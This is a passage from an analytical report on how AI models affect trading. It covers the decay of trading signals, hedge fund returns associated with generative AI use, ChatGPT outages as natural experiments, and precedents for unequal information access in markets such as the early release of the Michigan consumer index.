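Investors seem to have reacted slowly. Returns were no lower in the first two years after publication than just before it, then fell in the third and fourth years. They partly recovered in the fifth, so the yearly figures are noisy.

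### Luck or competition?

Later studies confirm the size of the decline but dispute its cause. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 predictors and found that the predictors' Sharpe ratios fell by 43% after publication. Each later year of publication added about 5 percentage points to the decline. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few shares, helped explain which predictors declined most. Measures of how easily other traders could exploit a predictor explained almost nothing more.

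Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, more directly challenge the idea that publication is the main cause of the decline. They had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns, ignoring economic theory. After the original data ended, these ratios kept 51% of their returns, compared with 53% for published predictors, and declined at a similar speed. If publication were the main cause, ratios that nobody had written about should have lasted longer, unless professional investors had found them independently.

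Trading on the accounting ratios that were strongest from 1963 to 1980 was, on average, no less profitable from 1981 to 2004, but after that it earned only 40% of the original returns. This timing suggests that the spread of the internet and cheaper trading also contributed to the decline.

Why a signal fades matters to a firm with exclusive access to an AI model, because secrecy protects a real signal from competitors but doesn't stop a false one from failing. Falck and colleagues therefore consider overfitting a bigger concern than competition for investors whose ideas leak out slowly.

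### The decline of GPT-4's headline strategy

Lopez-Lira and Tang report the yearly performance of their strategy, which trades on GPT-4's reading of overnight headlines. The table adds approximate 95% ranges, calculated with Lo's formula for independent daily returns.

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio before costs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.5 to 10.6 |
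| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.7 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

If the ratio declined at a constant rate, it halved about once a year. By 2024 the strategy was probably unprofitable for most traders. Costs of 10 basis points for buying and later selling a share reduced the ratio by about 1.7 over the whole period, which is more than remained by 2024.

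Lopez-Lira and Tang call this evidence "suggestive" of language models making markets more efficient, and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed. Chance may also have contributed. A straight line fitted to the four ratios, giving more weight to longer periods, falls by about 1.8 a year, roughly twice its standard error. Without the 64 days in 2021, the fall is about 1.4 a year and could easily be due to chance. The decline is also less clear for news released during trading hours.

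The timing casts doubt on the idea that ChatGPT caused the decline. More than half of the total fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, or GPT-4 until March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and that hedge funds and other asset managers sharply increased their use of generative AI that year. But few traders could have been using anything as good as GPT-4 then.

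Older language models may have started the decline. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studies a strategy that trades on the part of news that a company's financial characteristics do not predict. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the strategy's Sharpe ratio over five-year periods fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when earlier language models became widely available. The data end in 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused that decline.

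*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* provides better evidence that ChatGPT affects how quickly prices adjust. It uses ChatGPT outages as natural experiments and finds that prices absorb information more slowly while the service is down. This supports the idea that adoption is one cause of the decay, but does not show how much of the decline that Lopez-Lira and Tang found is due to adoption.

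### A model retrained every week

A strategy might also decay because its model becomes outdated. In *Trading with the Devil*, Zhang (2025) tested this with TimesFM, a model that forecasts series of numbers rather than reading text. Zhang retrained the first version of TimesFM every week on the latest 12 months of share prices, then simulated trading on prices recorded every second, buying when the forecast was above the current price and selling when it was below.

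The strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, despite the retraining, and so did Zhang's estimate of the best ratio anyone could have achieved with the model. Neither ratio changed abruptly when the developers published the model or its successor.

Zhang concludes that the market gradually absorbed the signals that such models find. But the decline began before TimesFM came out, so the model's public users cannot have started it. Other traders may have found the same patterns with different models, or the market may have changed for unrelated reasons. The retraining makes an outdated model a less likely explanation, though it only adjusted an existing model. We can also infer little from this result about reading company reports, because an edge in one-second price moves depends heavily on speed.

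### Estimates from 2026

The most specific recent estimate comes from a theoretical model. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate how long a signal takes to lose half its strength:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ is the monthly rate at which a signal would fade without AI, and δ is the additional rate caused by AI investors trading on similar forecasts. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life of 58 months. They then assume that 70% of institutions use AI and that the similarity of their signals is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, the half-life falls to 18 months, which implies δ is about 0.027, more than twice θ.

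Meng and Chen's figure of 18 months is a theoretical estimate that depends on how similar they assume the signals to be, and they tested their theory on simulated portfolios. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that AI could plausibly shorten a signal's life from years to months.

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which hedge funds using AI outperformed other funds at first but later lost much of that lead, even if they had adopted AI early.

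The blinded tests on 2026 data found no tradable drift in large US companies, but this is weak evidence that the same decline has run to its end, because the drift in large companies had been negligible all along. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data for 2021 to 2024, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 3.09 among the smallest third of companies and 0.06 among the largest third. Nobody seems to have repeated their test on small companies with 2026 data, which would show more clearly how much of the drift remains. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.3's ratings still predicted returns in 2024, which suggests that the decline was not universal.

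### Decay compared with the length of a lead

Mythos Preview was ahead of public models for about nine weeks, and Anthropic expected many other companies to match it within 6 to 12 months. The table shows how much of a signal's initial strength would disappear over these periods at the rates above.

| Half-life | Basis | Lost in nine weeks | Lost in six months | Lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
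| 12 months | Lopez-Lira and Tang's yearly ratios | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| 18 months | Meng and Chen's model with AI | 8% | 21% | 37% |
| 58 months | Meng and Chen's model without AI | 2% | 7% | 13% |

Even at the fastest rate, a signal would keep almost nine tenths of its strength over a nine-week lead. An exclusive signal might keep more, because these rates include the effect of competitors trading on the same information.

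The larger loss would come when a competitor got an equally good model. In the example with 100 traders, the favoured trader's profit fell by more than half as soon as one did. Real competitors would need time to adopt the model, but probably far less than the two years or more that investors seem to have taken to respond to academic research. A firm that already sends its news to a public model may be able to switch to a better one in a day.

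A short lead is worth most when prices correct slowly. The drift after headlines lasts about two days, so a firm can profit from that strategy only while its lead lasts. The news signal that Didisheim and colleagues studied predicts returns up to 18 months ahead. A firm that used a restricted model to find such opportunities could buy the shares during its nine-week lead and keep them. When competitors got the model and bought the same shares, they would push up the price, and the firm would profit sooner.

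Nine weeks is also too short to verify an advantage from trading results, so a firm would have to decide how much to trade based mainly on earlier tests.

### When weaker models capture most of the gain

A lead is worth little if competitors can earn nearly as much with the models they have. Before costs, trading the headline drift earned 29 basis points a day with GPT-3.5 and 34 with GPT-4, so the weaker model earned 85% as much. Sharpe ratios are a better comparison for investors who take equal amounts of risk, and GPT-3.5's was only 56% of GPT-4's.

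Trading costs increase the stronger model's relative advantage. Suppose both strategies replace their holdings at the rate Lopez-Lira and Tang report for GPT-4. If buying and later selling a share costs 10 basis points, the GPT-4 strategy earns about 15 basis points a day after costs and the GPT-3.5 strategy about 10. If it costs 15 basis points, they earn 5.5 and 0.5. A small improvement in forecasts can therefore determine whether a strategy is worth running, although the firm's profit would also be small and easily lost.

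A difference of 5 basis points a day would add about 2.2% to a portfolio over a nine-week lead. On $100 million, that is $2.2 million, far more than the cost of having a model read the headlines. But this estimate assumes that a restricted model would improve on today's public models as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, which nobody has shown.

Competitors with a different model of similar quality might capture even more of the gain. Zhang found that strategies built on the same pretrained model had similar risks and returns, and that the results for different pretrained models overlapped.

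### Renewing a lead

A firm that received every new model early could keep renewing its lead if each one found opportunities that public models missed. Anthropic released its last three public Fable models 12 and 10 weeks apart, so a firm that got each one nine weeks before the public would have been ahead for most of that time. No trading firm is known to have such an arrangement.

The firm would always be about one release ahead, so these leads would not accumulate. Its profit would depend on how much each release improved its forecasts. The improvement from one Fable model to the next may well be smaller than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

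Some evidence suggests that a better model can restore part of what a strategy has lost. Using a slightly different measure of drift, Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's returns per headline in each year. GPT-4 had no advantage in late 2021, but was ahead by 8.9 basis points in 2023 and 3.7 in early 2024. Its advantage therefore did not shrink steadily as the strategy declined. Zhang found that larger versions of the forecasting model Chronos earned higher returns with less risk, but took longer to produce each forecast.

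Competitors can renew their signals too, even without a new model. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) compares a regularly updated selection of 20 signals with a fixed one, both drawn from a standard set based on past prices and trading volumes. From January 2024 to January 2026, the updated selection's information coefficient was consistently high, while the fixed selection's fluctuated widely and sometimes turned negative. A firm that relies on early access but rarely updates its signals could fall behind one that uses a public model to keep searching for signals.

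## Do firms with better AI earn more from trading?

Hedge funds whose trades suggest heavy use of ChatGPT seem to have earned about 2% to 4% more a year on their US shares than funds whose trades suggest light use. But all these funds could buy the same models, so the gap can't show what a fund would have earned with a stronger one. The gap partly reflects differences in staff and resources, and some of it may come from how researchers measured AI use.

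### Inferring AI use from trades

Hedge funds rarely disclose which AI tools they use. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred this from the funds' quarterly reports of their US shareholdings. They had GPT-3.5 read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and answer 14 questions about each company's outlook, such as whether it expected its revenue to change. They converted each answer to a score from −1 to 1.

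For each fund and quarter, they measured how well five ordinary financial variables, such as company size and past returns, explained which shares the fund bought and sold. They then added the 14 scores and measured the improvement:

reliance on AI = R²(financial variables and AI scores) − R²(financial variables only)

R² is the share of the variation in trades that the variables explain. A fund counts as an adopter if the improvement in R² is too large to attribute to chance. By this test, 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. When the researchers surveyed 33 of the funds, 21% said they had adopted it by the end of 2022, 33% by 2023 and 63% by 2024, so the measure seems to track adoption across the industry fairly well, though it may be wrong about individual funds.

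Sheng and colleagues studied 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to 2024. From mid-2022, funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points more alpha per quarter than funds at the 25th, depending on the risk adjustment. That is 1.8% to 3.5% a year, the range they gave in their May 2025 draft and later rounded to 2% to 4%. The calculation compares heavier with lighter reliance, although they describe the result as the gap between adopters and non-adopters.

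These returns also differ from what the funds' investors received, because Sheng and colleagues calculated them from the shares each fund held at the end of a quarter. That method leaves out fees, short positions and trades opened and closed within the quarter.

Firms using the same public AI models differed widely in what they earned from them. Larger, older and more active hedge funds gained from AI, but smaller, younger and less active ones did not gain significantly. Results for asset managers without hedge funds were mixed. Staff seem to have mattered most. Among funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT came out, a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AI came with an extra return of 1.32% a quarter, compared with 0.25% among other funds.

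### Does AI use cause the higher returns?

Sheng and colleagues checked whether better funds had simply adopted AI first. Funds that appeared to rely heavily on generative AI in the first half of 2022 had not outperformed before then, but they did afterwards.

This makes it unlikely that the early adopters had always been better investors, but something else may have changed at the same time. Shares in AI companies rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. A fund with AI specialists might have bought them early because its staff understood the technology, regardless of ChatGPT's analysis of the companies' earnings calls.

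The measure of reliance has problems too. Goyal (2025), in conference slides also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*, pointed out that adding variables to an equation always raises R², even if they are useless. If a fund trades 55 companies, 14 columns of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.26 on average, which is also the average reliance in the study. Funds that trade few companies may therefore look like heavy users of AI. The test for counting adopters corrects for this, but the main return estimates use the uncorrected measure. The check on early adopters requires a statistically significant improvement, and its results are similar.

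Goyal also objected that a fund would score highly if it consistently did the opposite of what ChatGPT's answers implied. In the August 2025 version of the study, trades that agreed with the AI's recommendations earned an average of 2.57% a quarter, while those that disagreed earned 0.35%. This comparison does not fully answer the objection, because the researchers derived each recommendation from an equation fitted to the fund's own trades. A fund that regularly sold companies with good scores would get "sell" recommendations for them and count as agreeing with the AI. Goyal still believed the study's central result.

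### An earlier lead that disappeared

Hedge funds used other kinds of AI long before ChatGPT. Chen, Sialm and Xu studied 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024 and identified those whose strategy descriptions mention AI techniques for predicting prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their results, reports that before 2017 these funds earned about 50 basis points a month more than other hedge funds, or roughly 6% a year. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage.

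Over the whole period, AI funds beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 35 basis points a month. Comparing funds within a firm gives better evidence that AI caused the higher returns, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm may assign its best people to its AI funds.

Making the same trades doesn't seem to be why AI funds lost their lead. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. Calculations that assume AI investors receive very similar signals may therefore exaggerate how fast a trading advantage fades, at least for funds of this type.

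Most of these funds traded across whole markets, such as currencies and bonds, and most of the period predates capable language models. The results are therefore little evidence of how much traders can earn by using a model to read company reports. But they show that early users of a profitable technology can lose their whole advantage within several years.

### When access disappears

Unplanned outages let researchers compare trading with and without a model. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the research took place, give different figures for the fall, about 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and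 about 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

Trading volume did not fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that traders used ChatGPT for analysis and not to place orders. Volume fell more for companies with fresh news and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade often. Trades also moved prices less than usual, as they would if fewer well-informed traders were active.

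Professionals traded less without ChatGPT, so it was very likely of some use to them. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure anyone's profit, and some traders may have saved money by trading less.

Sheng and colleagues found that the link between reliance on AI and fund returns was weaker in quarters with more outages, but the difference was not statistically significant after fuller adjustments for risk. About 80% of the hedge funds they surveyed said outages had no noticeable effect on their work. One reason may be that large institutions use several competing models, as Cheng told Lee.

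A longer test came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The ban resembles tiered access more closely than an outage does, because only the Italian analysts lost access. But the study measured the number of forecasts, not trading profits.

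Neither kind of test can measure the advantage of a stronger model. An outage shows how much better traders do with a model than with whatever they use in its place, which in early 2023 was often no language model at all. Suppose an analyst can correctly interpret 100 reports a month unaided, 130 with a public model and 133 with a restricted one. An outage of the public model would show the gain of 30, but a firm with exclusive access to the restricted model has an advantage of only 3 reports, which can be measured only by comparing the two models.

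An outage also affects a firm's competitors. If they all lose the same model at once, the outage may not give any of them an advantage.

Outages at a single AI company could come closer to a comparison of better and worse AI, because users can switch to a competitor's model. A study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, described in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026), separates outages at one provider from simultaneous outages at several, using data on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. But the study examines how share prices react to news, not what firms earn from trading, and the competitor's model may be just as good as the one that failed.

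### Who gains when everyone gets the model?

Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou used ChatGPT to score how positive companies' earnings calls were over 19 years, then compared the scores with the trades of private investors and of short sellers, who are mostly professionals. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, reports that short sellers were already trading in line with the scores long before ChatGPT came out, while private investors began to do so almost immediately after its release. The private investors' new pattern almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages.

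Short sellers' trades meanwhile matched the scores less closely than before, according to the abstract of Renmin University's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025). The scores predicted returns about equally well before and after ChatGPT's release, so private investors who followed them should have made better trades, at least before costs.

Chang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT predicted returns better than FinBERT, an older model that many institutions used, because ChatGPT could process longer texts. The public release of a stronger model can therefore eliminate an advantage that professionals built with expensive older technology. Martin told Koziatek that the gap could widen again as institutions develop better tools.

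Short sellers' early alignment is hard to reconcile with Sheng and colleagues' finding that almost no hedge funds' trades matched ChatGPT's scores before 2022. Goyal raised a similar puzzle, since skilled investors and a good model should often have reached the same conclusions before anyone could use the model. The funds' quarterly reports omit short positions, which may explain part of the difference.

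Other evidence suggests that private investors with ChatGPT trade more without trading better. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and found that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during them. When ChatGPT was available, prices briefly fell further after these investors sold, then rebounded over the next few days, which He attributes to a shared overreaction. The effect was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. This may explain why Chang and colleagues, who studied trading around earnings calls, reached a more favourable conclusion.

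Even when professional and private investors both gain from AI, professionals may gain more. An experiment by Kim, Kim and colleagues gave people either transcripts of earnings calls or AI summaries suited to their level of financial knowledge. LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that the summaries improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others. Cheng and colleagues found that trading volume fell more among institutions than among private investors during outages. Lin, Cheng's co-author, told Chong that institutions can benefit more from automated, real-time analysis.

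### Faster research

Most of the public evidence that stronger models speed up investment research comes from firms with a commercial interest in saying so. Ken Griffin described the AI agent that reproduces finance papers, and Citadel, the firm he founded, competes for investors and talented staff. His earlier scepticism makes his account somewhat more credible, but Citadel has not published any resulting gain in returns.

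Faster research raises profits only if a firm can tell good ideas from bad ones. In an invented example, 1% of a firm's trading ideas are good. Its tests detect 80% of the good ideas, but 5% of the bad ones also pass by luck. The firm can trade up to 40 of the strategies that pass, and it picks them at random.

| Change to the firm's research | Strategies that pass | Real strategies traded |
|---|---|---|
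| None (1,000 ideas) | 58 | 6 |
| Ten times as many ideas | 575 | 6 |
| Twice the share of real ideas | 65 | 10 |
| Only 1% of worthless ideas pass | 18 | 8 |
| Ten times as many ideas, and only 1% of worthless ones pass | 179 | 18 |

Testing ten times as many ideas adds nothing by itself, because the firm still cannot tell which of the strategies that pass are real. If the firm also has a much stricter test, the extra ideas triple the number of real strategies. A stronger model could help by proposing better ideas or finding mistakes in the tests, but a firm that uses it only to produce more ideas may gain very little. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, similarly argues that as AI makes trading signals easier to find, firms may gain a greater advantage from checking whether the signals are real.

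A model's results also depend on the information a firm gives it. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model retrieves background knowledge about finance and then invents trading signals. The signals either had a Sharpe ratio of 0.965 or lost money, with a ratio of −0.109, depending on the quality of what the model retrieved. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on overnight headlines, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

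Hedge funds report that staff are a constraint. In a survey by Sheng and colleagues, over 70% of funds found it at least moderately challenging to fit generative AI into their work, and a similar share said the same about having the necessary expertise in-house. About 15% had trained or adapted their own generative models.

For firms that forecast prices with their own models, computing power may be the tighter limit. An AI agent might suggest 100 improvements to such a model in an afternoon, but the firm can check only as many as it has the chips to train and test. Mathematical skill could help the agent find a more efficient training method, but it could not supply more years of price history.

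### Better predictions or faster ones

Marc Khoury has said that Hudson River Trading's models become more predictive only by becoming slower. Every trading firm faces this tradeoff. His firm has an interest in how outsiders see its technology, but his point is easy to accept because a larger model has to do more calculations before it makes a prediction.

A simple calculation shows when the extra accuracy is worth the wait. Suppose a share is mispriced and half of the remaining error disappears every h seconds. A model that identifies a fraction q of the error and takes t seconds to answer can capture:

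captured share of the error = q × 2^(−t/h)

If a stronger model identifies 20% more of the error, it captures more overall only if its extra delay is less than about 26% of the time the error takes to halve. That limit is about a quarter of a second if the error halves every second, and almost 16 minutes if it halves every hour. The drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured after daytime headlines is closer to the hourly case.

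A slow model can also help with fast trading if a firm uses it overnight to write code, look for errors or design a smaller model that makes the predictions during trading hours. Early access to a stronger language model could therefore help even a firm that trades in microseconds, though the gain would depend on how good its researchers and existing systems were.

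## Does unequal access harm markets?

Nobody has measured how a restricted AI model affects the markets its users trade in. The nearest evidence comes from cases in which some traders could act on news before others. The cost to everyone else was small per trade, and in one case early access seems to have made prices adjust faster. Access to a stronger model could do more harm than early access to news, because the advantage could last for weeks, but it could also improve prices more.

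### Four harms and a benefit

The most obvious harm is that other traders lose money. When one trader beats the market by a dollar, the others together must fall short of it by a dollar. An index fund that rarely trades loses little this way, but someone who trades every day could lose a lot.

Better-informed traders can also make trading more expensive for everyone. Market makers lose money to them and make up for it by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. This overlaps with the first harm, because other traders pay for much of the favoured firm's profit through the wider spread.

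Investors who expect to lose to traders with better models may stop doing their own research, which would make prices reflect less information. Firms may also spend heavily just to stay ahead of each other.

The benefit is more accurate prices. After a well-informed firm trades a share, later buyers and sellers get a fairer price, and companies that issue new shares raise an amount that better reflects their prospects.

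### How a market maker sets the spread

Adverse selection is the loss a trader suffers by dealing with someone better informed. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $99 or $101, with equal probability. Ten of every 100 traders know which value is correct, and the other 90 buy or sell at random.

If the market maker bought and sold at $100, it would lose $1 to each of the ten informed traders and break even on the rest. To break even overall, it sells at $100.10 and buys at $99.90. It then loses 90 cents to each informed trader, $9 in total, and earns 10 cents from each of the other 90, also $9.

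A trader with a better AI model would rarely be certain. The general rule in this example is:

spread = 2πd(2q − 1)

Here π is the share of traders who are informed, q is the probability that they are right, and d is the distance from the current price to each of the two possible values, which is $1. If the informed traders are right 55% of the time, the spread is 2 cents. If a stronger model raises that to 60%, the spread doubles to 4 cents.

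The same trades also make the price more accurate. In the original example, where informed traders are always right, a purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the chance that the share is worth $101 from 50% to 55%. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, the estimate is 88%, and the market maker's prices centre on about $100.76.

If 20 of every 100 traders are informed, the initial spread doubles to 40 cents, but the market maker needs only five extra purchases to become 88% confident, which takes about 25 trades on average instead of 100. Uninformed traders pay more per trade at first but for a much shorter time, so over a long run of trades they lose roughly half as much. They may therefore be better off when more competing firms have the same information.

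### Would other investors give up?

In the earlier example, 100 traders who studied a company's results each earned $985. Once one of them also had an exclusive finding from a restricted model, the other 99 earned only about $880 each. If the research costs $985, so that everyone was breaking even before, about seven of those 99 would have to stop doing it before the rest broke even again.

This would hardly make the price less informative. The price would reflect 98.9% of what the results reveal instead of 99.0%, along with half of the exclusive finding. The loss could be greater for the stock of a small company that few people follow. If only two traders study it and one gives up, the price reflects half of what they know instead of two thirds.

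### A two-second head start

The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy and publishes the results as its Index of Consumer Sentiment. A surprising figure can move the whole stock market. In 2007 the information company Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute the index, for more than $1 million.

Thomson Reuters released the index to its ordinary clients at 9:55:00 a.m. It sent the same figures at 9:54:58 to about a dozen high-frequency traders, in a format their computers could read. Each paid over $6,000 a month for this two-second lead. Thomson Reuters advertised the service to fast traders, but most people learned of it only from press reports in June 2013.

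On 8 July 2013 the New York Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, who was investigating the practice, announced that Thomson Reuters had agreed to stop it. He objected that two seconds was "more than enough time" for these traders to take unfair advantage. The university later chose Bloomberg as its distributor, which ended early access permanently, according to a second statement by the Attorney General. Since January 2015 everyone has received the index at 10:00.

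In *Early peek advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) studied trading in S&P 500 futures, which let people bet on the index's value, during 54 releases from January 2009 to June 2013. Traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, worth about $175 million, in the first second of early access, compared with about 87 contracts a second at quiet times.

On the 22 days with the most disappointing figures, the futures price fell by an average of 10.4 basis points in that second. On the 21 days with the best figures, it rose by an average of 6.9. At least 85% of each move happened within the first 200 milliseconds. The price had finished adjusting by the time ordinary clients received the index, so anyone who traded after 9:55:00 got a price that already reflected the news.

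The early traders' profits came from people whose orders were already in the market at 9:54:58. On a typical bad-news day, the early traders could have made at most about $200,000 from the contracts traded in the first 200 milliseconds, assuming they sold every one at the old price. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied individual shares on Nasdaq and found that traders who accepted other people's offers during the two seconds earned substantial profits, as one would expect if early access increased adverse selection.

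### Did early access improve prices?

To find out whether early access caused the fast adjustment, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with one that all investors received at the same time, from a survey of American businesses outside manufacturing. A surprise of typical size in either index moved the futures price by a little over 8 basis points in the first second. The table shows what happened over the next four seconds, with volatility given as a multiple of its normal level.

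| | Price move, to June 2013 | Price move, from July 2013 | Volatility, to June 2013 | Volatility, from July 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan index | −0.44 basis points | 0.87 basis points | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Business survey | 3.07 basis points | 1.19 basis points | 3.9 | 2.5 |

While early access lasted, the price stopped moving after the first second of trading on the Michigan index but kept drifting after the business survey. Once early access ended, the price drifted after both. The drift after the Michigan index changed by 3.19 basis points relative to the drift after the survey. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

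Hu and colleagues argue that the fastest traders would have had an advantage even with a simultaneous release. Early access led them to trade mostly with each other, which used up their advantage before ordinary investors arrived.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Hu and colleagues had only 34 releases after the change, and the market's reaction to all the indices they studied had weakened by then. The benefit was also small, since a company raising money gains almost nothing from a price that is accurate a few seconds sooner. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that faster adjustment does not prove the market as a whole is better off.

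### Company filings that arrived early

The SEC, the US markets regulator, accidentally gave some traders a head start. About 40 subscribers, who paid roughly $15,000 a year, received new company filings from a contractor, often a few seconds to several minutes before the filings appeared on the SEC's website. After the Wall Street Journal reported the problem in October 2014, the SEC promised to fix it.

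The delays were largely random, which makes this a good natural experiment. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014) timed 42,619 filings for an early version of their research, *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, and found a median delay of 26 seconds. In 92% of cases, nobody traded the company's shares before the public could read the filing.

When people did trade, prices moved a further 6 to 9 basis points in the direction of the news for each additional 100 seconds of delay. This overstates what subscribers could reliably earn, because the researchers used later prices to decide whether a filing was good or bad news, while subscribers had to judge it at once.

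Prices took five or six minutes to reflect half of the news in a filing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even professionals needed that long to work out what a filing meant, though market makers may also have been slow to notice that someone was better informed.

The delays seem to have misled the public too. When subscribers had a lead of more than 100 seconds, 20% to 30% of the price move after the public release reversed over the next four days. Jackson and colleagues attribute the reversal to other investors who didn't know the news was old and reacted to it a second time. Some of them would have paid too much or sold too cheaply.

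*Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the research, examines how subscribers used their lead time. Delays were longer at certain hours of the day, so subscribers could roughly predict them. When they could expect a longer lead, they traded less intensely and prices absorbed the news more slowly. This fits Kyle's theory that an informed trader trades patiently when there is time to spare.

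The final sample contained 36,352 filings, about half of which reported trades by company insiders, according to a summary by Jiang, Jackson and colleagues (2019). Subscribers traded fastest and most heavily on announcements that an investor had acquired more than 5% of a company. Such news moves prices a lot and is easier to interpret than reports of other corporate events.

### What speed races cost

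Traders can profit at others' expense even when everyone receives the same news at the same time. When the price of an S&P 500 future jumps in Chicago, offers to buy and sell related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept those offers before the traders who posted them can cancel.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much these races cost. They obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large UK companies, for 43 trading days in 2015. Most market data leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not who lost. The study's 2.2 billion messages include the failures, such as a request to cancel an offer that someone else had just accepted.

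The average company in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these companies' shares, and six trading firms won 82% of the races.

An average race was worth about £2, but together the races cost investors as much as a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading, as measured by spreads, by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, with estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how long a race can last.

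To win these races, firms build microwave links between cities and lay cables across oceans. Nobody outside the race benefits when a price adjusts a few millionths of a second sooner, so most of this spending is probably wasted from society's point of view. Firms keep part of the $5 billion prize as profit instead of spending it on equipment.

Competition over AI models would be less wasteful if better models helped firms find information that prices did not yet reflect. But if ten firms each pay for a stronger model and all find the same mispriced share on the same morning, nine of them add very little to the accuracy of prices.

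### How far these cases carry over

In the Michigan and SEC cases, favoured traders received the same facts sooner than other investors. In speed races, faster traders react sooner to facts that everyone has. A firm with a stronger model would draw better conclusions from public facts, and other investors might not reach those conclusions for a long time.

The benefit to prices could therefore be much greater than with the Michigan index, which everyone was going to see two seconds later. Suppose a model finds a footnote showing that a company is worth 5% less than its share price implies, and other investors would have missed it until the company reported a loss a year later. The model's user could make the price more accurate for most of that year by selling the shares.

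The harm could also be greater because it would be harder to avoid. An investor who knew about the Michigan arrangement could avoid it by not trading for two seconds on release days, but no investor could reasonably have stopped trading for the nine weeks in which Mythos Preview had no public equivalent.

The harm depends largely on how many trading firms have the stronger model. The dozen or so clients who received the Michigan index early competed away their advantage in a fraction of a second. A single firm with exclusive access for weeks would have reason to trade slowly, as the SEC subscribers did when they expected a longer lead. Its profits would be larger, and prices would take longer to become accurate.

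Secrecy could make the harm worse. A firm with a better model has no reason to announce that it is trading on the model's conclusions. Market makers would then have to guess how much adverse selection they face, and other investors might react to news that the price already reflects, as they seem to have done with the SEC filings.

Market makers such as IMC might have the stronger model themselves. A market maker that understands news better can correct its prices before informed traders take advantage of them, so it could afford a narrower spread. Competitors without the model would trade with more of the informed traders, and some might leave the market. If too many left, the favoured market maker could widen its spread again.

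### When everyone uses the same model

Giving everyone the same model would remove one kind of unfairness but could make markets less stable. Suppose 100 funds each misread a report and buy or sell $1 million of a company's shares by mistake. If their errors are independent, most of the trades cancel out, typically leaving a net order of about $10 million. If all 100 funds make the same error because they use the same model, the net order is $100 million.

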